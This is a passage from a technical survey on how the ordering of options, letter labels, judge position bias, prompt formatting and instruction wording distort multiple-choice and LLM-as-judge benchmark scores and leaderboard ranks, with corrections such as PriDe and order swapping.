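|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
| Vicuna 33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
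| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Llama 30B scores higher than GPT-3.5-turbo when every correct answer is at A, although it trails by 14 points on the original test. The favoured letter differs between models, even those of one family trained on the same data, so the letters' frequency in the training data is unlikely to explain the bias by itself.

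Moving the answers can't show whether a model favours a position or a letter, because an option that moves from second place to fourth also changes its letter from B to D. Zheng and colleagues therefore altered the letters. To measure the bias, they computed the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct option is A, B and so on, then took the standard deviation. They didn't just count how often the model chose each letter, because an uneven answer key would make those counts uneven even for an unbiased model. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points.

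In one experiment, researchers scrambled the option letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. Because any letter could then appear in any position, a preference for a position could no longer favour a particular letter. If position bias had caused the differences between letters, they should have disappeared, but they barely changed, with a standard deviation of 5.1. In another experiment, the researchers removed the letters and had the model give the text of its choice. This removed the effect of any preference for a letter, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that token bias was the main cause in GPT-3.5-turbo.

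Removing the letters in the second experiment also changed the scoring. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and the open models switched from letter scoring to text scoring, so some of the improvement may come from the new scoring method. *Look at the Text* (2024) raises the related objection that work on selection bias had looked only at the first token, which left open whether the answers that instruction-tuned models write out are equally sensitive.

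Token bias does not fully explain the results for every model. Without letters, Llama 30B's standard deviation on MMLU fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and that of Llama 2 13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other in the Llama 2 models. They conclude that token bias is the more important cause and that position bias exists but varies irregularly with the model and the task.

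Simple changes to the prompt did not help much. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order left the standard deviation at 6.1, and letting it reason step by step brought it down only to 4.5. Replacing the letters with numbers gave 3.8. Five solved examples reduced the bias in most models but could also redirect it, as in Llama 30B, which avoided C without examples but favoured it with them. Dropping the letters isn't practical either, since it lowered the 20 models' accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

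### Estimating the letter preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation). It resembles contextual calibration but estimates the bias from real questions with their options rotated.

PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two terms, one for the letter and one for the option beside it:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z_{q,I}}\; P_{\text{letter}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

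Here $d_i$ is the *i*-th letter, *q* the question, *I* the order of the options and $o_{I(i)}$ the option beside that letter in this order. The number $Z_{q,I}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The content term represents how strongly the model favors the option for its content, which the equation assumes does not depend on the order.

Now rotate the *n* options so that each appears once beside each letter, and average the logarithm of the observed probability over the *n* rotations. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

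$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \log P_{\text{letter}}(d_i \mid q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P_{\text{content}}(o_j \mid q) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log Z_{q,I}$$

Each letter has been paired with every option once, so the second and third terms on the right are the same for all letters. The letters' averages therefore differ only in the letter term. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the letter preference, or prior, without using the answer key.

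In an invented example, a question has two options, X and Y. When X is labeled A and Y is labeled B, the model gives A a probability of 0.70. When the options are swapped, it gives A a probability of 0.55. The raw answer is A both times, which means X in the first order and Y in the second.

1. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean. For A this is √(0.70 × 0.55) = 0.620, and for B it is √(0.30 × 0.45) = 0.367.
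2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the prior is 0.628 for A and 0.372 for B.
3. In the first order, dividing gives 0.70/0.628 = 1.11 for X and 0.30/0.372 = 0.81 for Y.
4. In the second order, it gives 0.55/0.628 = 0.88 for Y and 0.45/0.372 = 1.21 for X.

The corrected answer is X in both orders, with a probability of 0.58 after rescaling. This agreement is no evidence that the assumptions hold, because with two options and a prior taken from the same question, the calculation always gives the same result in both orders.

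Rotating every question would multiply the cost by the number of options. PriDe does it for a small sample, typically 5% of the test, averages the resulting priors and uses that one average for all the other questions, which then need only a single run each. On a four-option test the total cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times that of an ordinary run. The average changes for the 20 models, without solved examples, were:

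| Method | Cost, ARC | Spread across letters | Accuracy | Cost, CommonsenseQA | Spread across letters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the letters | ×1 | −5.1 | −2.9 | ×1 | −6.2 | −7.0 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | ×1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | ×1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | ×2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | ×2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| Rotating and averaging every question | ×4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | ×5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

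(ARC is a test of school science. The spread is the standard deviation described above, in points.)

PriDe achieves more than half of full rotation's reduction in bias with a small fraction of the extra computation. It improves accuracy much less than full rotation, which also benefits from averaging several answers to the same question. The effect of PriDe varies widely between models. On ARC, PriDe with a 5% sample raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 36.0% to 45.8% but did not help GPT-3.5-turbo. It increased the spread of Llama 2 70B, which had little bias to begin with, from 2.3 to 5.2.

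The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two, which fits the hesitation hypothesis. A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others. PriDe removes token bias and position bias together, because each letter keeps the same position in the rotated prompts, so it can't measure how much of each bias a model had.

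### Putting the correct option in every place

The mean scores in the table of moved answers are within a point of the original scores. MMLU's correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the four letters, so a model that picks one letter too often gains about as much on questions where that letter is correct as it loses on the rest. A tester can make the gains and losses cancel exactly by asking each question four times, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn, and averaging the results.

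Suppose that a model ignores what the options say. On a given question it picks A with probability $p_A$, B with probability $p_B$ and so on, and these probabilities stay the same when the options move. With the correct option at A, its chance of being right is $p_A$; with the correct option at B, it is $p_B$. The mean over the four placements is

$$\frac{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}{4} = \frac{1}{4},$$

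because the model must pick one of the four letters. The result holds for every question and for any preference, however extreme. A model that always answers A gets 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and one that chose the letters as Llama 30B did on a balanced sample of MMLU would get 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8%. Both average 25%.

Under letter scoring, a model that gives the same letter in all four placements of the correct answer is right exactly once per question, so its average is exactly 25%. For such a model, balanced placement removes both sampling noise and the effect of an uneven answer key, either of which could be mistaken for a few points of remaining knowledge on WMDP.

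The derivation requires the model to choose one of the letters. With generation scoring, a model that sometimes refuses or writes nonsense will average less than 25%. The derivation also does not cover a model that exploits a dataset artifact such as option length, because that model's choice follows the option's text when the order changes. Nor does an average of 25% show that a model ignores the options, since a model that always finds the right option on a quarter of the questions and always chooses a particular wrong one on the rest has the same average.

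### Reasoning models on the LSAT

GPT-3.5-turbo and the Llama models of 2023 are long out of date, and the total scores of some newer models hardly change when the options are reordered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled.

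| Model | Original order (%) | Shuffled (%) | Right only in the original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 17 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 150 | 158 |
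| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 130 | 129 |

Every model's total changed by less than one point. The strongest models' individual answers were nearly as stable as their totals, but those of the two small models at the bottom of the table were much less stable. After the shuffle, the 7B model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 158 right that it had previously got wrong. The outcome therefore changed on 30% of the test, while the total rose by 0.8 points. A total reflects only the difference between gains and losses, and a random shuffle makes the two about equal.

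Ku takes this symmetry as a sign that the small models answer partly at random and have no position bias, but a model that always chose the first option would also lose about as many questions as it gained if the correct answers were spread evenly across the positions before and after the reshuffle. Better evidence against position bias is that all the models chose each letter about equally often. When Ku asked the 7B model the same questions five times without reshuffling the options, the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of them, so many of its 308 changes would probably have occurred without the reshuffle.

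The large models may be less stable on harder tests. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to change its answers. If the questions had been hard enough that GPT-5 scored 60%, the order of the options might well have mattered more.

On ordinary knowledge questions, the bias toward certain letters can be slight even without reasoning, as Bhatt and Ivanova's MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B showed. But an even spread of answers over the letters doesn't show how often individual answers change when the options are reordered.

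### How often answers change, and where they go

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) separates these two quantities. The study used letter scoring to test 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options, and asked every question once per rotation of the options. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content in different rotations. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

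A common way to measure selection bias is to pool all the answers and take the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Ok and colleagues show that under balanced rotations this number is exactly the flip rate times the skew. If a model always chooses nitrogen, its answer lands once on A, once on B, once on C and once on D as the options rotate, so this question adds equally to all four shares. Only questions with changing answers can make the shares uneven. Writing *f* for the shares of all answers, *g* for the shares among the changing questions, FL for the flip rate and *K* for the number of options,

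$$f = (1-\text{FL})\cdot\frac{1}{K} + \text{FL}\cdot g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{std}(f) = \text{FL}\cdot\operatorname{std}(g).$$

Two models can be equally biased by the pooled measure even when the order of the options affects four times as many of one model's answers. For example, a hypothetical model answering four-option questions might change its answer on 10% of them when the options are reordered, and always choose A on those. Another might change its answer on 40% of the questions, and on those choose A 43.75% of the time and each other letter 18.75% of the time. Both models would choose A 32.5% of the time overall and each other letter 22.5% of the time.

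The flip rate can also be used to quantify the ceiling effect in the LSAT results. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its *K* rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed *K* times the error rate. With five options and 98.8% accuracy, this limit is 6%. Across the 41 models, higher accuracy went with a lower flip rate (a rank correlation of −0.95), and the relation held even where the limit had no effect.

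Ok and colleagues' data support both explanations from 2023, associating hesitation with whether an answer changes and letter preference with the direction of the change. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one typically had the smaller gap between those probabilities 85% of the time. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka could infer this hesitation only indirectly. The association is still a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips. The skew followed the letter preference that PriDe estimates.

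Dividing out a model's prior preference for each letter, as PriDe does, mainly reduced the skew toward certain letters, and almost as many answers still flipped when the options were reordered. In the reverse-order method, the tester asks each question with the options in a given order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and chooses the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips and left fewer cases in which reordering the options reversed the ranking of two models. Both methods roughly halved the amount by which accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer, so that figure alone would make them look equally good. Applying the prior correction first and the reverse-order method second reduced both the skew and the flips.

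The earlier example with X and Y shows why correcting for a letter prior can leave the flips in place. That example used a prior from the question itself, but in practice PriDe uses an average from other questions. The corrected answer is X in both orders only if the average prior for A is between 0.55 and 0.70. With a prior of 0.50 the corrected answer is A in both orders, and with 0.75 it is B in both orders, so in either case the model chooses X once and Y once. Correcting with an average can therefore remove the overall lean towards A while the answers to many close questions still change with the order, some because the correction now favours B.

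Fewer flips do not necessarily mean more right answers. The reverse-order method reduced flips partly by selecting the same wrong option in every rotation. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate and the skew alongside accuracy.

Reporting all three would be especially useful for a model that scores near 25%, as unlearned models often do. Under letter scoring, a model that ignores the options gives the same letter in each rotation, so its answer flips on every question. Even if its letters varied at random, it would choose the same content in all four rotations on only 1 question in 64. A model that averages 25% but chooses the same content in every rotation on half the questions must therefore be responding to what the options say. This stability may not reflect any knowledge of the subject, because always choosing the longest option would also produce it.

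## Changing the order of the answers a model judges

Open-ended questions, such as a request for travel advice, have no answer options to score, so testers often show two models' answers to a third model, the judge, and ask which is better. The order of the two answers can bias the judge's verdict, just as the order of the options can bias a model's choice in a multiple-choice test. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in the judges of the time and proposed three remedies.

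### Same answers, different verdicts

The test used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, which cover nine categories, including common sense, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 and ChatGPT served as judges. They compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, with answers from ChatGPT and from Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model, so ChatGPT judged its own answers in one comparison. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 and then explained the scores. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment.

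Wang and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The conflict rate is the share of questions on which the two verdicts (win, tie or loss) differed.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins, shown first | Vicuna wins, shown second | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
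| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

As judges, GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second.

The conflict rate was much lower against Alpaca, probably because Vicuna's answers were clearly better. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when the two answers' scores differed by one point or less, and were fairly stable when they differed by three or more. A fixed bonus for the answer shown first would produce this pattern. It resembles the multiple-choice results, where answers changed mostly when a model's top two options were close.

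The scores presumably came from GPT-4 itself, so this is weak evidence about real differences in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) avoids the problem by using teachers' comparisons of how easy texts were for students to understand. Its model judges also changed their verdicts mostly on pairs that people had ranked close together.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to ask the judge for its explanation before its scores, because an explanation written after a score can't have influenced it. Wang and colleagues also had the judge repeat the whole evaluation several times, with some randomness in its output, and averaged the scores.

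The second is to run both orders and average over them. With *k* runs in each order, the final score of an answer *R* is

$$CS_R = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^{\,i} + S_R^{\prime\, i}\right),$$

where $S_R$ is its score in first place and $S'_R$ its score in second place. Suppose a judge would give answer X a 7 and answer Y a 7.5, but adds a point to whichever comes first. With X first, X wins by 8 to 7.5. With Y first, Y wins by 8.5 to 7. The averages are 7.5 for X and 8 for Y, so Y wins, because the bonus has added half a point to each.

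The third remedy sends the uncertain cases to people. Three runs in each order give six verdicts per question, and their entropy measures how much they disagree:

$$-\sum_{v\,\in\,\{\text{win, tie, loss}\}} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the six verdicts that are *v*. Six wins give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each verdict give the maximum, 1.10. People then decide the 16 of the 80 questions (20%) with the highest entropy.

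To check the remedies, three of the paper's authors independently compared the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers, shown in random order, and their majority opinion served as the reference. The table gives each method's agreement with that majority, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two sides gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone, so 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

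| Method | GPT-4 (%) | Kappa | ChatGPT (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, then explanation | 52.7 | 0.24 | 44.4 | 0.06 |
| Explanation, then scores | 56.5 | 0.29 | 52.6 | 0.23 |
| The same, average of three runs | 58.7 | 0.30 | 53.2 | 0.24 |
| The same, average of six runs | 60.9 | 0.33 | 55.6 | 0.27 |
| Three runs in each order | 62.5 | 0.37 | 58.7 | 0.31 |
| The same, with people deciding 16 questions | 73.8 | 0.56 | 71.3 | 0.52 |

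Putting the explanation first helped ChatGPT most. Combined with averaging over three runs, it also cut ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%. The benefit of swapping the order is less clear. The fairest comparison is between six runs in one order and three runs in each order, since both use six runs. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4, or about one question out of 80, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT, or about two or three questions.

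The last row overstates the method's agreement with people, because the people's majority opinion both decided the 16 questions and served as the reference for them. Those questions automatically count as agreements. On the other 64, GPT-4 agreed with the majority about 43 times, or 67%, and ChatGPT about 41 times, or 64%. The individual annotators averaged 71.7%, which is also somewhat inflated because each annotator's vote helped to form the majority. Choosing the 16 questions by entropy was still useful, because it gained GPT-4 nine agreements, compared with about six if they had been chosen at random.

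### Order effects in judges from 2026

The judges of 2023 are obsolete, and their conflict rates are now of historical interest. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and reported how often 17 of them changed their verdict after a swap. They used MT-Bench, where the reference is people's preference between two chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where it is objective correctness. A selection of their results:

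| Judge | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench (%) | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench (%) | Agreement with the key, JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 67.6 |
| Mean of all 17 | 9.9 | 17.3 | |

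On JudgeBench, the judges that were usually right seldom changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, while those that were right only about two-thirds of the time changed it on a quarter to more than a third of the pairs. Order effects are therefore worst for the judges a tester already has most reason to doubt. Accuracy and flips are linked in a similar way in multiple-choice tests.

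Repeating a comparison without swapping the answers will not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest preference for one position. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on MT-Bench almost as often as Qwen when the answers were swapped (18.1% of pairs), but its changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Its repeated runs were also less consistent, at 0.888, so some of its changes were probably random variation rather than an effect of order.

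The figures come from a single prompt template, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. The rates might differ with full reasoning, and they also depend on the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, found an average error after swapping of 31.4% across eight judges, with 24.4% for the best judge. Swapping the answers therefore remains a sensible precaution, even with judges that do well on MT-Bench.

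Judges' agreement with people has improved less than it seems from the percentages. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched people's preferences on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called a tie, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to that correction. However, their formula gives a kappa of 0.78 for 85% agreement when the chance of agreeing is one in three, so most of the gap must have another cause, presumably that the kappas include the ties.

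### Grading one answer at a time

Unlearning studies also use model judges for written answers, but the judge often grades only one answer at a time, so there is no order to change. It sees a question, the true answer and the unlearned model's answer, and decides whether the model still revealed the information. Order matters again when a study compares the unlearned model's general answers with the base model's. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure how much quality the model has kept.

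The grade a model gives a single answer can still depend on the instructions. In the 2023 tests, asking ChatGPT for its explanation before its score changed its agreement with people by eight points. A grading scale is also a list of options, so a judge might favour a score because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the scores until each has appeared equally often in every position.

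Vague criteria also cause disagreement between judges. *GRACE* (2026), an unlearning study, had three judges grade the same answers. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for whether an answer was coherent, 0.66 for whether it leaked the forgotten information and 0.45 for "deviation quality". The leakage figure is the most worrying, because the test is meant to detect leakage. Judges can agree much more closely. In *REDaCT* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 94 of 100 answers about forgotten TOFU authors. But two models can make the same mistake, so researchers also need to compare the judges' labels with people's.

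Several studies have made that check on unlearned models. Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, with yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six people reviewed 360 of these verdicts, and the judge matched them far better than ROUGE-L did. The reviewers saw each verdict before deciding whether it was right, which may have influenced them. The two percentages the study reports measure agreement among the reviewers, who were unanimous on 96.7% of the answers and agreed in pairs 97.8% of the time on average. The questions had short factual answers that are easy to grade, such as the number of seconds the space shuttle Challenger flew before it broke apart.

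*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure, in which the human rater did not see the judge's labels. On answers about 192 TOFU facts, the rater and the judge agreed 81.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. For full leakage, where the answer reveals the whole fact, kappa was 0.86, so most of the disagreement must have been about less clear-cut answers. Half the sample was answers that two judges had disagreed on, so agreement on typical answers is probably higher.

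Two studies of models that process images as well as text compared a model judge's average scores with those given by people. In *MLUBench* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for an unlearned model differed from those given by two doctoral students by an average of 3 percentage points across ten groups of questions, and by at most 7. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) had five experts grade 1,080 items. Their averages on the forget set were 0.15 to 0.74 points above the judge's, which ranged from 3.5 to 9.4. As with total test scores, averages can be similar even when the graders disagree about individual answers.

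*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports the closest agreement between annotator and judge, at 98 of 100 items. Its annotator also could not see the judge's verdicts beforehand. However, the paper studies a different kind of forgetting. It tests whether software agents delete stored memories on request, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

These checks support using model judges to detect a plainly stated fact, but they provide less evidence about partial leaks. Even rare mistakes can matter when a test counts a fact as remembered if any one of many answers reveals it. Singh and colleagues ask 15 rewordings of each question in their own dataset, each with and without unrelated solved questions in front, which gives 30 answers per fact. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of the failed answers as correct, and these errors were independent, it would count 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of the forgotten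 facts as remembered. The error rate must have been far lower for at least one method, which trains the model to answer "No idea" and scored 0% on this test. However, such refusals are easy to grade, and a judge has many more chances to make a mistake when a model gives confused or half-right answers.

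## Formatting, wording and leaderboard ranks

Many leaderboards, which publicly rank models by benchmark score, use multiple-choice tests that software can mark without a judge. Their ranks still depend on details of the prompt and the scoring. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) changed such details on MMLU and recorded how far 11 open models moved up or down the ranking.

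### Which changes moved the ranks

The original ranking came from letter scoring with a zero-shot prompt on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Alzahrani and colleagues then changed:

- **The options.** They shuffled them, put the correct one beside the same letter in every question, or replaced the letters with common symbols ($, &, #, @) or rare characters such as œ and §.
- **The prompt and the scoring.** They removed the subject's name from the instruction, wrote "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:", and replaced letter scoring with text scoring. In one version of text scoring the prompt listed the options ("hybrid" scoring), and in the other it did not ("cloze" scoring).
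- **The solved examples.** They used trivial questions, questions from other subjects, or the test question itself with a right or wrong answer.

Eleven models form 55 pairs. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how many pairs reversed order and the most places any model moved.

| Change | Pairs reversed | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option always beside one letter | 4 to 15 | 10 |
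| Text scoring, options not shown | 13 | 5 |
| Common symbols for letters | 11 | 4 |
| Rare characters for letters | 10 | 4 |
| Text scoring, options shown | 8 | 4 |
| Trivial solved examples | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| "Correct Answer:" | 2 | 1 |
| Subject name removed | 1 | 1 |

The abstract gives the largest change in rank as eight places, which matches Llama-2-7B-chat's rise from tenth to second when the correct option was always B. But Llama-2-7B rose further, from last place to first, when the correct option was always A. Both moves come from the models' preference for certain letters. Changes to the symbols or the scoring method moved models by up to five places, while the two small changes of wording had little effect.

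When all five solved examples had the same correct letter, accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than the models' ordinary five-example scores on the same three subjects. The apparent fall of 12 to 28 points comes from comparing scores on those three subjects with a baseline that covers all 57.

### Why ranks can change when scores barely do

Suppose three invented models score within two points of each other, and a tester changes the format:

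| Model | Old format (%) | New format (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 61.0 | 59.8 | −1.2 |
| Q | 60.2 | 60.3 | +0.1 |
| R | 59.4 | 60.5 | +1.1 |
| Mean | 60.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

The ranking turns upside down although the mean stays the same and no score moves by more than 1.2 points. If models *i* and *j* start with scores $s_i > s_j$, and the new format adds $d_i$ and $d_j$ to them, their order reverses when

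$$d_j - d_i > s_i - s_j.$$

A prompt change can reverse the ranks of two models only if its effects on their scores differ by more than the gap between them. A format that lowered every model's score by ten points would not change the ranks.

Real leaderboards have gaps this small. On the original test, Yi-6B was third with 61.12% and Llama-2-70B-chat fourth with 61.11%, a difference of about one question. Removing the subject's name from the prompt swapped them. Yi-34B led the runner-up by almost eight points and kept first place under every change in the table except moving every correct answer to option A.

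Some changes affected models very unequally, so crowding does not explain everything. Scoring the answer text without showing the options lowered Yi-6B's score by 18.7 points and Llama-2-7B's by only 1.0. It also narrowed the range of the 11 models' scores from 32 points to 9. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B had overfitted to the benchmark's usual style, but they could not check because its training data is not public. When they shuffled the options on 300 questions from three subjects, the mean score of the 11 models fell by only 1.9 points, but Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and dropped from third to ninth.

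Alzahrani and colleagues recommend text scoring with the options shown because it reduced selection bias. Their scores give this some support, since shuffling reversed 12 pairs under letter scoring but only 6 under the recommended method on the same 300 questions. However, the method lowers scores by 4 to 17 points on the full MMLU test, and they acknowledge that it is not completely robust.

### Separators, spacing and capitals

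In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing the wording. Their tool, FormatSpread, breaks a prompt format into parts, such as the label "Passage", the colon after it and the line break before the next label. It then makes new formats by changing separators, spaces, capital letters or the numbering of items. The *spread* is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

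Testing hundreds of formats on every question would cost too much, so FormatSpread searches for the extremes:

1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's accuracy, which reflects the results so far.
2. It draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution.
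4. After spending half its budget this way, it looks for the worst format by picking the lowest draws.

The search runs more tests on formats that look promising, but it can still select those with few results. With 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 single-question tests, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the tests equally among the formats came within four points.

Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5. They kept the same solved examples in the same order, so only the format varied. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. On another, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

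With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Testing more formats can widen a spread but not narrow it, so these figures do not show that Llama-2-70B was more sensitive than the models tested with ten formats. GPT-3.5 was also scored differently because its token probabilities were not available.

A good format for one model was often not good for another. Sclar and colleagues found that when either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, switching to a second format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Giving every model the same prompt makes a comparison repeatable, but the prompt may still favour one model.

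### Paraphrased instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases for 25 tasks, and a member of the group removed the faulty ones, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. Another 14 tasks had 7 to 12 paraphrases written by people. The main tests used 16 instruction-tuned open models and 100 questions for each instruction.

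To measure how well the rankings agreed, they used Kendall's *W*:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}(R_i-\bar{R})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2(n^3-n)}{12}$$

Here *n* models are ranked under each of *m* instructions, $R_i$ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of those sums. *S* measures how far apart the sums are, and $S_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. *W* is 1 when every instruction gives the same ranking, because the sums are then as far apart as possible. It is 0 when the sums are all equal, as happens if each model's high ranks under some instructions are offset by low ranks under others.

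*W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from a collection called BIG-bench Hard. On the tasks with human-written paraphrases, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.91. For 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid instructions that put more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another.

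The same edit could raise one model's score and lower another's, even within a model family. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 26 items, presumably one per letter. A rise from 5 correct answers to 21 is very unlikely to be due to chance, though small differences on such a test could be.

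Sampling noise probably explains some of the reordering elsewhere too, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. But a Friedman test, which checks whether scores differ systematically between instructions, was significant on 21 of the 25 tasks, so noise does not explain all of the reordering.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key character for character, so a right answer in an unexpected form was marked wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the instability that earlier studies had blamed on the models.

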